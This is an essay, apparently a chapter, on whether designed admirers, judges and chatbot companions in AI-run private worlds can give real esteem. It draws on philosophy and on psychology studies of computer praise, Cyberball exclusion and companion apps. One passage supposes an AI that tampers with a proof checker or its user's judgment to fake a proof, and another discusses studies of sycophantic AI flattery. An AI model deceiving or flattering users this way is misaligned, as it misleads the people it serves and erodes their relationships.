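The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit think this is only partly true. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), they accept it for virtues. If Nora gives to charity to win our approval, we have less reason to think she would give when nobody was looking. But a pianist who obviously wants to impress us may still play superbly, and we can admire the playing while thinking the pianist immodest. Most of us would also find it somewhat shameless not to care at all what others thought.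 So Nora may still get the admiration she wants.

The greater obstacle is that Nora's admirers cannot decide to esteem her, because esteem is an involuntary response to how someone appears to us. If a critic offered to think well of her for a fee, she would know that he was selling something else. According to Brennan and Pettit, he could sell her three related services: attention to her work, favourable testimony about it, and public association with her. But if he sold them openly, they would look insincere.

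A designed admirer seems to avoid this obstacle, because nobody pays it to pretend and it cannot help admiring Nora. An honest critic cannot help admiring a good poem either, but the critic's response depends on the poem, while the admirer's depends on a decision its maker took before Nora had written anything. An involuntary response is worth having only because it normally depends on what it is a response to.

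Elster considers the objection that people can reach such states indirectly, as when someone who cannot fall asleep by trying takes a pill. A designed admirer might produce esteem in a similar way. But the pill works because sleep is the same state whatever causes it, whereas esteem is a judgment about somebody, and a state that would be the same whatever that person did is hardly a judgment.

The world's designer could instead control what an honest reader sees. Brennan and Pettit mention that someone who wishes a writer well can read the books the writer is proud of and ignore the embarrassing early ones. Nora's world could contain readers who see only the ten best of her hundred poems. They would admire those ten sincerely and for good reasons, though they would overestimate how often she writes well. Authors already do much the same when they burn their drafts, and few people think this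 makes their readers' admiration worthless.

### The honest designed judge

A defender of private worlds could accept all this and propose a different inhabitant, a conscious judge whose maker built it to appraise poems accurately and left it free to despise Nora. If it praised 99% of good poems and 1% of poor ones, its praise would raise her confidence that a poem was good from 50% to 99%, well above what the human critic's praise could achieve. Unlike the master's servant in Hegel's story, it would also be free to withhold recognition.

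Brennan and Pettit (2004) say in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that esteem is worth more when it comes from observers who are attentive and discriminating, whose testimony others value, and who are themselves esteemed in the field. The judge could be more attentive and discriminating than any human, but its testimony would mean little to Nora's friends outside unless they had heard of the judge and trusted it.

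This isolation has a further cost if, as Brennan and Pettit assume, good reputations in different fields reinforce each other. In their formula, reputations of *X* and *Y* in two fields combine into an overall reputation of

*X* + *Y* + *cXY*

where *c* is a positive constant. Suppose Nora has a reputation of 4 as a nurse and 3 as a poet, and *c* is 0.5. If the same people know about both, her overall reputation is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13. If only the inhabitants of her private world know about her poetry, the two reputations add up to just 7.

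The judge would also need to be protected from replacement. Suppose Nora can replace any judge who dislikes a poem, and each judge is only as accurate as the human critic, who praises 20% of poor poems. If she tries up to ten judges and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one praises a poor poem is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. At least one would almost certainly praise a good poem. Praise won this way would therefore raise her confidence that the poem is good from 50% to only 53%, even though every judge was honest.

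Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives a more general account of what goes wrong when somebody controls one side of a relationship. The norms of personal relationships, such as commitment and reconciliation, presuppose three conditions:

- **Independence.** What each party contributes comes from that party and not from an outsider's specifications.
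- **Non-control.** No outsider can alter at will how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability.** No outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.

Lange argues that today's AI companions fail all three. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed sexually explicit role-play, and users then described their companions as cold or as a different person. They could complain to the companion, but the company had made the change.

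Lange compares this to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and tells Christian what to say to win Roxane's love. In a private world, the AI running it could play Cyrano's part. An occupant with access to the controls would be in the odder position of Roxane dictating her own love letters. A judge whom neither Nora nor the AI could alter or replace would satisfy non-control and non-substitutability. Whether it also satisfied independence would depend on how much its origin mattered.

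The judge exists because Nora wanted one, but that alone does not seem to discredit its opinion. Many children exist because their parents wanted them, and their later opinions of their parents still count. But a human critic compliments Nora by reading her poems when he could have read somebody else's, and a judge created to read them has not chosen her over anyone. The designer could reduce this problem by giving the judge other interests and other poets to read.

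The judge's standards are a bigger problem. Suppose Nora loves strict rhyme, and the designer gives the judge the same taste. Its praise would then show that she had succeeded by her own standards, but not that those standards were any good.

The designer could take the standards from elsewhere. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), which applies Hegel's and Honneth's ideas to AI, suggests that a machine trained on human writing belongs in a fractured way to the "we" that forms each of us. The paper speculates that people might receive "nonconscious recognition" from it, a fourth form besides love, rights and esteem. A judge trained on centuries of criticism would at least have standards that nobody had made up for Nora. But the long-dead critics never read her poems, so the judge could only estimate what they would have thought. Its estimate could be excellent evidence about her poems, but it would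 not be esteem from the critics.

### Whether upbringing is also design

Someone might reply that nobody chooses their own standards. Parents, teachers and fashion shape a human critic's taste, and some parents do so deliberately. If a judgment lost its value whenever somebody else had shaped the standards behind it, no judgment would have value.

Lange distinguishes upbringing from specification. Upbringing shapes a person's dispositions, but those dispositions then belong to the person and persist under outside pressure. Parents can control a child's environment but cannot specify the child's whole personality. Employers face the same limit. A café manager can set a barista's hours and menu but not the barista's whole manner with customers, and parents who dislike a nanny's temperament have to hire a different nanny.

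Part of this is a difference in skill, but skill cannot be all that matters. If it were, a clumsy designer would make better judges than an expert would, simply because more of the judges' features would be accidental.

The purpose of the standards seems more important. Two mothers might both want their sons' respect. One teaches her son to value honesty, and he may grow up to notice if she cheats her customers. The other teaches her son that whatever she does is honest. If the first son respects his mother, she has earned it by a standard she could have failed. The second son's respect was settled before she did anything. Upbringing resembles the honest judge when it teaches general standards, and the designed admirer when it teaches the conclusion. Nozick draws a similar line when he bans designed wishes but allows general principles.

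A capable AI could blur the distinction between the judge and the admirer by searching for respectable general standards under which Nora's poems would do well. The judge would apply these standards honestly and might even defend them in argument. One test is whether the designer would have chosen the same standards if Nora had written differently. If the designer would have kept changing the standards until she passed, the judge's praise is as uninformative as the admirer's.

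### From a scripted hero's welcome to a free inhabitant

These differences suggest an order of cases, from a scripted character to someone much like a stranger in the outside world.

| Inhabitant | Conscious? | Could judge Nora badly? | What its praise gives her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted character | No | No | A pleasant scene |
| Accurate but unconscious appraiser | No | It could give a bad score | Information |
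| Conscious designed admirer | Yes | No | Sincere admiration, whatever she writes |
| Honest judge whom Nora can replace | Yes | Yes, but may lose its place | Esteem, with less information the more often she replaces judges |
| Honest judge with a secure place | Yes | Yes | Informative esteem, by standards chosen for the role |
| Inhabitant who grew up there and may leave | Yes | Yes, or could ignore her | Esteem much like a stranger's |

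The order is not the same for every purpose. The unconscious appraiser tells Nora more about her poems than the conscious admirer does, but with the admirer there is at least somebody who admires her. (Conscious admirers would also have moral claims of their own.)

Games already have scripted characters who praise every player as a hero. Friedman thinks a future in which most people spent most of their time with such characters could be far more corrupting than clubs where nearly every member has a grand title.

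The inhabitant at the bottom of the table might be a woman whose parents also live in Nora's world. She has her own friends, has read other poets, and knows that she can move elsewhere. Nobody designed her taste to suit Nora, so she is an independent mind. But Nora would have no more claim on her attention than on that of a stranger outside, and the woman might never open Nora's book.

Recent philosophical work is mostly about admirers that are not conscious. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that respect between moral agents depends on each recognising the other's authority to make demands. A chatbot cannot return this recognition, so, on this argument, people who treat it as though it can are failing to respect their own dignity. Monti et al. (2026) combined one researcher's experience of using Replika with ethical and legal analysis. They see a subtle form of dehumanisation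 in products that invite emotional engagement but cannot reciprocate it.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that a user cannot be a friend to an existing AI companion, even if she accepts that it cannot care about her. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, and the companion has no good of its own because it has no needs or interests independent of somebody else's. Lott and Hasselberger reject Nancy Jecker's proposal of a one-sided "e-friendship" with robots and Kate Darling's comparison of robots with pets. They accept Darling's point that people can love an animal that does not love them equally, but note that an animal has a good of its own.

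Their argument adds to Kojève's point about the master. The master could have taken the servant's opinion seriously but did not. With an unconscious admirer, Nora would have nobody to take seriously, however humble she was. The argument does not apply to conscious inhabitants, whose lives can go well or badly.

The argument from dignity may imply that people degrade themselves when they thank their cars or argue with characters in novels, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Arto Laitinen takes an intermediate position on social robots. In his view, their feedback mixes objective information with simulated recognition, and people can enjoy it without deceiving themselves as long as they do not treat the robot as a full person. Experiments can test whether people respond to praise from machines as they do to praise from people.

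### Forgetting that the admirers are designed

Laitinen's position depends on knowing what the robot is. Occupants would lose that knowledge if they forgot they were in a simulation, as Yampolskiy suggests.

Designed admirers would be far more convincing if Nora forgot that they were designed. If she took them for ordinary critics, praise from one of them would raise her confidence that a poem was good from 50% to 82%, whether or not it was good. If a thousand such poets each showed an admirer one poem, and half the poems were good, all thousand would be 82% confident, including the five hundred whose poems were bad.

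Elster noted that someone who decides to adopt a belief for its benefits, regardless of whether it is true, must also forget having decided, or the belief will not survive. Brennan and Pettit point out that a critic can sell his favourable attention if he hides that he expects something in return. If someone ordered a private world and then forgot doing so, the transaction would be hidden from the buyer.

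Nora might agree to all this beforehand, so the deception need not be against her will. People also consent to some ordinary deceptions, such as a magician's tricks, but they know they are being tricked. If Nora permanently forgot the arrangement, she could never reconsider whether she wanted it.

One of Yampolskiy's ideas for measuring occupants' satisfaction offers a partial remedy. The AI could ask them for their opinion inside the simulation, then again outside while they watched a recording of themselves. Suppose Nora watched herself weep with joy as a hall full of unconscious characters rose to applaud. She may have wanted mainly the feeling if she was happy for herself as she watched, but if she was mortified, she wanted esteem. Her answers inside and outside the simulation could conflict, and Yampolskiy does not say which should count for more.

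### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes on their brain and feel as if they were making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick thought we should not plug in for life. We want to do things, not just feel as though we had done them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

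A private world is less empty than Nozick's experience machine, because Nora really writes her poems and can be patient or lazy about it. But if the world's inhabitants are unconscious, she has no audience. Nozick wrote in 1989 that one distressing thing about the machine is that each person is alone in the illusion. He found it less objectionable if everyone shared the same illusion, but still objectionable. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. He argues that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good as life outside it, though he mainly has shared worlds in mind.

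The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman, from the 1994 article "Me and My Life", concerns esteem more directly. The man dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him only so they could borrow the car, and his neighbours pretended to respect him for the sake of his charitable donations. His business partner had been embezzling money, and the company was about to go bankrupt.

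The main theories of well-being disagree about him, and about Nora after she has forgotten where she is.

According to hedonism, a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, the businessman did as well as a man with the same experiences whose family really loved him. Nora likewise loses nothing if her admirers are unconscious, provided she never suspects it.

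According to desire theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want, whether or not they know it. The businessman wanted people to respect him, and they did not. While Nora knows that her admirers are game characters, she may want only an enjoyable evening from them, and she gets it. Once she has forgotten, she wants real people to admire her, and nobody does. Forgetting would therefore make her happier but leave a larger desire unsatisfied. A defender of forgetting could answer that her earlier wish to forget also counts. By Yampolskiy's standard, forgetting is acceptable only for people who would choose it after fuller knowledge and reflection.

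Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The lists vary, but they often include friendship, knowledge and achievement. The businessman was badly off in all three and had only his contentment. Nora's poems, if good, would count as an achievement, but she would be badly wrong about her life and would have no friends if her characters were unconscious. An honest judge with a secure place could correct her opinion of her work and might become a friend.

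Kagan was less certain that the businessman himself was badly off. He suggested that what benefits a person must make some difference to that person, and the neighbours' secret contempt made no difference to the businessman. The businessman might therefore have been well off even though his life was going badly. If that is right, false esteem could make Nora's life go worse without harming her.

We may also pity the businessman for reasons that would not apply to Nora. Real people betrayed him and looked down on him, whereas unconscious characters would have no opinion of Nora at all. Lacking esteem seems less bad than being held in contempt, so anyone who uses the businessman to criticise private worlds should leave the adultery and the embezzlement out of the example.

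### Attachment to the life one has

Most philosophers share Nozick's reaction. In a survey that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2023, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would. But people often prefer to keep what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Entering the machine would mean giving up the life they know, so a refusal might show only that they are attached to it.

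In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to an experience machine by mistake all along. They could return to their real lives, or stay connected and have their memory of finding out erased. About half chose to stay, including when the scenario said they were really rich artists in Monaco. When it said they were really in prison, a large majority stayed.

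About half the students chose to leave the program. Nearly all of them should have left if people cared only about reality, and few should have if people cared only about pleasant experience, since leaving meant giving up a tolerable life for an unknown one. Those who stayed may also have wanted more than pleasant experiences, such as to keep parents and friends they could not bear to lose, even after learning that those people were part of the program.

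In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the attachment by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Opinion was fairly evenly divided. The strong majority against the machine therefore seems to depend partly on how philosophers have described the choice. None of these experiments tested esteem separately, so they do not show how many people would accept false admiration if everything else in their lives were real.

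Status quo bias could also affect people's later judgments about private worlds. Newcomers might reject designed admirers because they were used to human ones. After forty years among designed admirers, the same people might refuse to give them up. That refusal would be no better evidence of what was good for them than their initial rejection.

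## Experiments on esteem from machines and simulated people

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people react when a computer praises them, rejects them or competes with them, and more recently they have followed people who talk to chatbots for weeks or months. Experiments can show how much of people's response depends on believing that somebody is there, but they cannot settle whether false esteem is worth having.

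Praise from a machine might have three separate effects: momentary pleasure, lasting relief from the need for esteem, and weaker efforts to win esteem from other people. Momentary pleasure alone would not satisfy the occupant of a private world for long. If people stopped trying to impress each other, they would be worse off if they still felt the need for esteem, but it would matter less if that need had really gone away.

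### Flattery from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. The player thought of an animal, and the computer tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When it guessed wrong, the player typed a new question to help it do better, and the computer commented. One group received praise and believed it reflected the quality of their questions. Another group received praise but knew it had nothing to do with their questions. The rest received neutral feedback.

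Compared with the neutral group, people who received empty praise were in a better mood, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better. They reacted much like the people who believed the praise. The empty praise was no better evidence of good work than the praise from Nora's designed admirer, but it still seems to have raised people's opinion of their work.

The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference between sincere and empty praise. Groups that small reliably reveal only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which are very large for psychology.

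In *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, Miura and Nittono used a version of the same game and also measured self-esteem. They recruited 60 students and told them that the computer's comments were random. The computer mostly praised one group's questions, mostly criticised another's, and made no comment to the third. The table shows some of the average scores.

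| Measure | Praise | Criticism | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness (3 to 12) | 8.59 | 7.31 | 7.25 |
| Liking for the computer (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 3.69 | 4.58 |
| Self-esteem about academic ability (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 3.15 | 3.21 |

Praise made the students calmer, but they liked the praising computer no more than the silent one. The small differences in self-esteem could easily be due to chance, and two other measures of self-esteem did not change either. Criticism made the computer clearly less likeable. These results come from 50 students, after Miura and Nittono left out ten who gave extreme answers.

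In a separate experiment with 72 students and a general-knowledge quiz, praise backfired slightly. Students rated the praising computer as less responsible and sensible than the silent one, and some said its comments were hard to believe or annoying. Miura and Nittono suspect that students took the compliments as sarcasm.

The students in the guessing game did not entirely accept that the comments were random. Asked how far the comments had reflected their performance, they gave an average answer of 4.9 out of 10. People who know that praise is empty may still half believe it, which would help to explain why flattery worked in the 1997 experiment. An occupant who knew that the inhabitants were designed might half believe them too. But the only study here that measured self-esteem directly found that praise soothed people without making them think more of themselves.

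### Exclusion by a computer

Cyberball is a game of catch on a screen. The participant usually believes the other players are people elsewhere, but a program controls them. In the version psychologists use to study rejection, the other players throw the ball to the participant once or twice and then only to each other.

*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball experiments, with 11,869 participants in total. After a game lasting only a few minutes, excluded players scored on average more than 1.4 standard deviations worse than included ones on measures such as mood and self-esteem. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen included player would do better than a randomly chosen excluded one about 84% of the time. Few experimental treatments in psychology have such a large effect.

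Zadro and colleagues (2004), in *How low can you go*, tried to make the exclusion harmless by convincing participants that they were playing against a computer. It still reduced their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much as exclusion by people did. The researchers then told other participants that the players, human or computer, were following a script. Exclusion hurt these participants about as much, although they had no reason to take it personally. *Excluded by robots* (2021) mentions similar results from games with computer-generated humanlike characters.

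Exclusion also hurts when people have little to gain from being included. In one experiment, participants lost 50 cents every time they caught the ball, and they still disliked being left out. In another, exclusion hurt even when participants believed that the other players sympathised with the Ku Klux Klan. The first pang seems to come before any thought about who is fit to judge, although by Kojève's standard, rejection by people one despises should not matter. Sociometer theory would predict this early reaction, since a warning signal is most useful if it is quick.

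Exclusion seems to hurt people only when they perceive some hint of another mind. When researchers removed the human features from a similar game and did not ask players to picture the scene, exclusion distressed only the players who thought of the other participants as choosing what to do. So a game character who turned away at a party could probably hurt an occupant who knew it was artificial, but software that showed no sign of a mind probably could not.

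Simulated acceptance can also please people. Players who receive more than their fair share of throws feel better than those who receive an equal share. But most of these players think that people are throwing the ball to them, and the pleasure may not last. Hartgerink and colleagues found no sign that the effects of exclusion shrank with the time since the game, but they were comparing measurements from a single laboratory session. They say it would be unethical to exclude anyone for months or years to see what happened.

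### Beating a person or a program

The experiments on flattery and exclusion suggest that the appearance of esteem may be enough. People reacted to friendly words and to being left out of a ball game even though they knew that neither reflected real admiration or dislike. Research on competition gives a reason to doubt this.

In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2013, participants played a tank-shooting game against opponents whom the researchers described as human or computer-controlled. Winning activated brain areas that respond to rewards. Two of these areas, the dorsal striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responded more strongly when participants thought they had beaten a person. A computer could also compete convincingly and lose, so the response depended on more than the contest itself.

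But participants had only the researchers' word that an opponent was human. The experiment shows that it matters whether people *believe* they have beaten a person, but it did not test whether it matters if that belief is true. An occupant who forgot that rivals were programs would presumably respond to beating them as if they were people. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot show whether the deceived businessman was badly off.

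It is also unclear how much more participants enjoyed beating a person. Their ratings of pleasure correlated with activity in a third area, the ventral striatum, but the stronger responses to beating a human were in the other two. In a newer imaging study, *Altered social and cognitive control interactions during decision-making in social anxiety*, the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly when participants learned the result of a competition against a human, but the caudate, which is part of the dorsal striatum, responded more weakly. This comparison seems to combine wins with losses, so it need not contradict the earlier result. But it would be a mistake to treat activity in any one of these areas as a measure of pride.

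If people do care more about who loses to them than about who excludes them, the reason may be that exclusion hurts with little thought, whereas pride in a victory depends on what one thinks the victory means. A rubber snake can similarly frighten someone who knows that it is rubber. Characters that an occupant knows are artificial might therefore be better at hurting the occupant than at satisfying them.

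### Replies from language models

The computers in these older experiments gave very limited responses. A language model can respond in detail to someone's account of a quarrel or a bereavement, which makes it much more comparable to a human listener.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought had written it. AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that these effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and by other people.

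*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports an experiment in which AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers randomly attributed each one to a person or to AI. Participants found replies more empathetic if they thought a person had written them. The more they suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. This suspicion could damage real esteem in a future of private worlds. If a friend outside sent Nora a warm letter about her poems, she might wonder whether the AI that ran her world had improved it on the way.

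*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that such labels had a fairly small effect. About 1,050 people rated advice that the researchers attributed to a human, to AI or to both. Participants rated "human" advice as more empathetic than "AI" advice by 0.27 standard deviations. On the same assumption as for Cyberball, a randomly chosen rating of "human" advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of "AI" advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Participants rated advice attributed to both as no more empathetic than advice attributed to AI alone. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

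*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates that people who could choose tended to want empathy from a human, even though they rated AI's replies higher. They may have rated only the message but considered the sender as well when choosing, just as someone might prefer a friend's note to a better-written card from a shop.

This distinction may also explain some conflicting findings. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that in some studies people find social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate, while in others it produces meaningful responses. Researchers may get different results if they ask people whether a reply was good than if they ask whether they would rather have heard from someone else.

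Some benefits of conversation may not depend on the listener. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. Putting a worry into words may help much as writing a diary does. A private world could provide this benefit, but the benefit is different from esteem or recognition.

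### Agreement and the effort to repair relationships

Flattery from AI could lead people to make less effort with each other even if it never satisfied their need for esteem. In a preprint on sycophantic AI, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report two experiments. In one, participants read about an imaginary dispute and an AI model's response to it. In the other, they talked with a model about a real conflict from their own past. In both, flattering responses made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

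People ordinarily have to apologise at times to keep others' good opinion. Someone who has just heard from a machine that they did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, although the other person in the quarrel is as angry as before. The experiments measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they do not show how many friendships people would lose. They do show that praise can reduce effort without meeting the need that the effort was meant to serve.

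The same thing could happen to an occupant who sometimes met real people. After a week with inhabitants who always took their side, the occupant might find a friend who disagreed unreasonable. A designer could prevent some of this by making the inhabitants argue back, as long as the occupant could not replace them.

### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots are built for friendship or romance. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested one of the most popular, Replika, on 183 adults. They randomly assigned some to chat with it for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and others to play word games for the same time. Participants answered questions about loneliness and their relationships on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

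Chatting made no significant difference to loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes a sense of belonging in one's community. This counts against both the fear that a chatbot quickly draws people away from their friends and the hope that it quickly relieves their loneliness. But the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would often miss differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

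This trial is more informative than most earlier studies because it used random assignment and included a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano mention several earlier studies that lasted three to five weeks. Only one of them had a comparison group, and the people in that group kept using AI as usual.

People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human also reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting company leads people to attribute a mind to the chatbot, and that as a result it influences the rest of their lives. The word-game group showed no such pattern.

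This part of the study is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as human. The main measure of the chatbot's effect on relationships also did not distinguish harmful effects from helpful ones, so a woman who said that it had greatly improved her marriage would score the same as one who said that it had greatly damaged hers. The result still suggests that a machine's company affects people more if they believe it has a mind, as an occupant would if they had forgotten that their companions were machines.

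### A year on Character.AI

Observational studies can follow people for longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other invented personalities. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those, or about a quarter, had stopped using the platform.

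People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Many people can evidently stay interested in chatbots for more than a few weeks.

Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. Less time with people went with lower well-being, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbots and well-being that runs through time with people:

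−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher would have well-being only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower through less time with people. After allowing for time with people, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and well-being. If chatbots did harm these users, the average harm was very small and seems to have come mainly from replacing human company.

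The order of events is uncertain, however. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being in both surveys but time with people only in the second. Users might see less of their friends because they spend their evenings with chatbots, or they might turn to chatbots because their friends have moved away. People who seek out companion chatbots are often lonely already. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study in which 90% of students who used chatbots were lonely, a much higher rate than in comparable student populations. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and those who had become much happier or much lonelier may have been less likely to reply.

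The short trial and the longer survey are compatible. In the trial, ten minutes a day made no detectable difference on average, and in the survey, heavy use over a year was associated with slightly lower well-being. Neither gives much support to the idea that artificial company lastingly relieves the need for human company. But Zhang and colleagues mention other studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard, so some users probably benefit, at least for a time.

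### An app with only artificial followers

In September 2024 the developer Michael Sayman released SocialAI, an app that offers something closer to an audience than the conversation with one character that most companion apps provide. It looks like an ordinary social network, but its user is the only human on it. Users choose the kinds of follower they want, such as fans, sceptics or trolls, and artificial accounts reply to whatever they post.

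SocialAI's followers use up no human attention, so every user can have a crowd of them at the same time. In this respect, each account is already a small private world with scripted characters, except that its user knows the followers are artificial and spends the rest of the day among people.

SocialAI's choice of followers allows for users who want more than praise. Someone might choose sceptics to test an argument, or trolls for the fun of a fight. But users decide how much opposition they face, so winning over a sceptic there means less than winning over a stranger who had never heard of them.

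Popularity would be poor evidence that such an app satisfies the desire for esteem. People might use it as a diary that replies, to practice for posting elsewhere, or as a joke. AI companions in general are no longer unusual. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. This shows that many people find the companions entertaining or useful, but teenagers who use them a few times a month have not given up on human friends.

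What users do next would be more informative. If they lost interest in compliments from their friends after receiving a hundred artificial ones, that would suggest the app had met their need. Posting the same message on a human network and anxiously counting the replies would suggest it had not. The researchers would also have to check how users felt a month later, since people can lose interest in something without being satisfied.

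### From weeks to a lifetime

The participants in all these studies went on living among other people, including parents, colleagues and neighbours whose opinions they had not chosen. If participants stay well, chatbots are probably not harmful as an addition to ordinary social life, but the studies do not show whether people could live well with esteem from chatbots alone.

The time spent is also very different. Ten minutes a day for 21 days is three and a half hours. A person who spent 16 hours a day in a private world for 40 years would be there for about 234,000 hours, roughly 67,000 times as long. Three weeks is too short to reveal problems that take years to appear. It is also too short to show whether people who missed independent minds at first would gradually stop missing them.

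The results from Character.AI may not extend to a life with no human contact. If time with people matters as much as the survey suggests, and the effect is linear, reducing that time by two standard deviations would lower well-being by about 0.3 standard deviations, which would be noticeable but hardly catastrophic. But the effect may be linear only within the range of ordinary lives. Someone who sees friends once a week instead of twice still has friends, and losing the last friend could be much worse than losing one of five.

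Applying these results to private worlds could also make those worlds look worse than they would be. Today's chatbots are mostly text or a voice on a phone, while the inhabitants of a private world could share meals with the occupant, hold their hand and remember forty years of conversation. The Character.AI survey measured time that people spent together in person, so its results don't show whether people benefited from touch and familiar faces, which unconscious characters could imitate; from the company of a conscious being, which a designed inhabitant could provide; or from knowing someone who had been free to spend the evening elsewhere.

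## Being right and being acknowledged as right

When a geologist whose profession laughed at her theory wants to be right, she may want the theory to be true, to feel certain that it is, or to have her critics concede that they were wrong. In ordinary life these often come together, because good evidence makes a theory's author more confident and eventually persuades the critics, but in a private world she could get one without the others.

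Certainty is the easiest to supply because it is a state of her own mind. The AI running her world could show her only rocks that fit the theory, or it could act directly on her brain. For the certainty to last, she would probably have to forget that she asked for it.

Whether the AI can also make her belief true depends on what the belief is about. If she thinks there is silver under the hills of her private world, the AI can put some there. But if her theory is that a single enormous flood carved a valley in the real world, nothing that happens in her private world can change how that valley formed.

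### A proof that P does not equal NP

Yampolskiy illustrates the appeal of personal universes with a passage by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which an endless number of beings live in simulated paradises and get whatever they choose, whether adventure, nonstop sex or "a proof of P≠NP". The passage comes from a Scientific American interview, *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, where Aaronson says, half in jest, that this is how "part of me reflexively responds" when someone asks about utopia. But a proof is a different sort of request from adventure or sex.

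P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that a computer could quickly solve every problem in NP.

A giant Sudoku solution is easy to check, but finding one seems to require searching an astronomical number of possibilities. So when Aaronson gave the interview, most people who study the question expected that P does not equal NP, though nobody has proved it either way.

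An AI can arrange an adventure for an occupant, but it can give her a valid proof of a statement only if the statement is true, because a valid proof reaches its conclusion by correct steps from true assumptions. If P equals NP, no world contains a valid proof that it doesn't. Even if P does not equal NP, a proof might not exist, because the usual axioms of mathematics might not settle the question, a possibility Aaronson mentions.

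An AI determined to please the occupant could still make her *believe* she had a proof. This would take some effort because, as Aaronson explains, a simple program can check a proof line by line if its author writes out every step. The AI would have to tamper with the program or her judgment so that a bad step looked sound, or give her a valid proof of a different statement that she mistook for the right one. Mathematicians outside also have to watch for this kind of mistake. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that when the proof-checking language Lean confirms a statement, people must still make sure it is the one they meant.

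The AI could also try to make it look as if P equals NP. It might pause her mind while the computers outside worked on a puzzle, so that a box on her desk seemed to solve it instantly. But a puzzle with 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Unless there is a shortcut, no pause would be long enough to search them all. She could also check any solution the box produced, so a wrong one would not fool her unless the AI interfered with her checking.

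If a proof exists, a sufficiently capable AI may find it and give her exactly what she asked for. But she would owe the proof to the AI's mathematical ability, not to her private world, since the AI could just as well have given it to someone outside.

### The past, the physical world and morality

The same is true of history. Suppose an occupant is convinced that Richard III did not murder his nephews, the princes in the Tower of London. The AI could build a fifteenth-century London in which the boys grow up and have children. This might make a good story, but it would have no bearing on what happened to the real boys. The AI might do more for the occupant's wish to be right by searching archives and testing bones, though it might then find that Richard was guilty.

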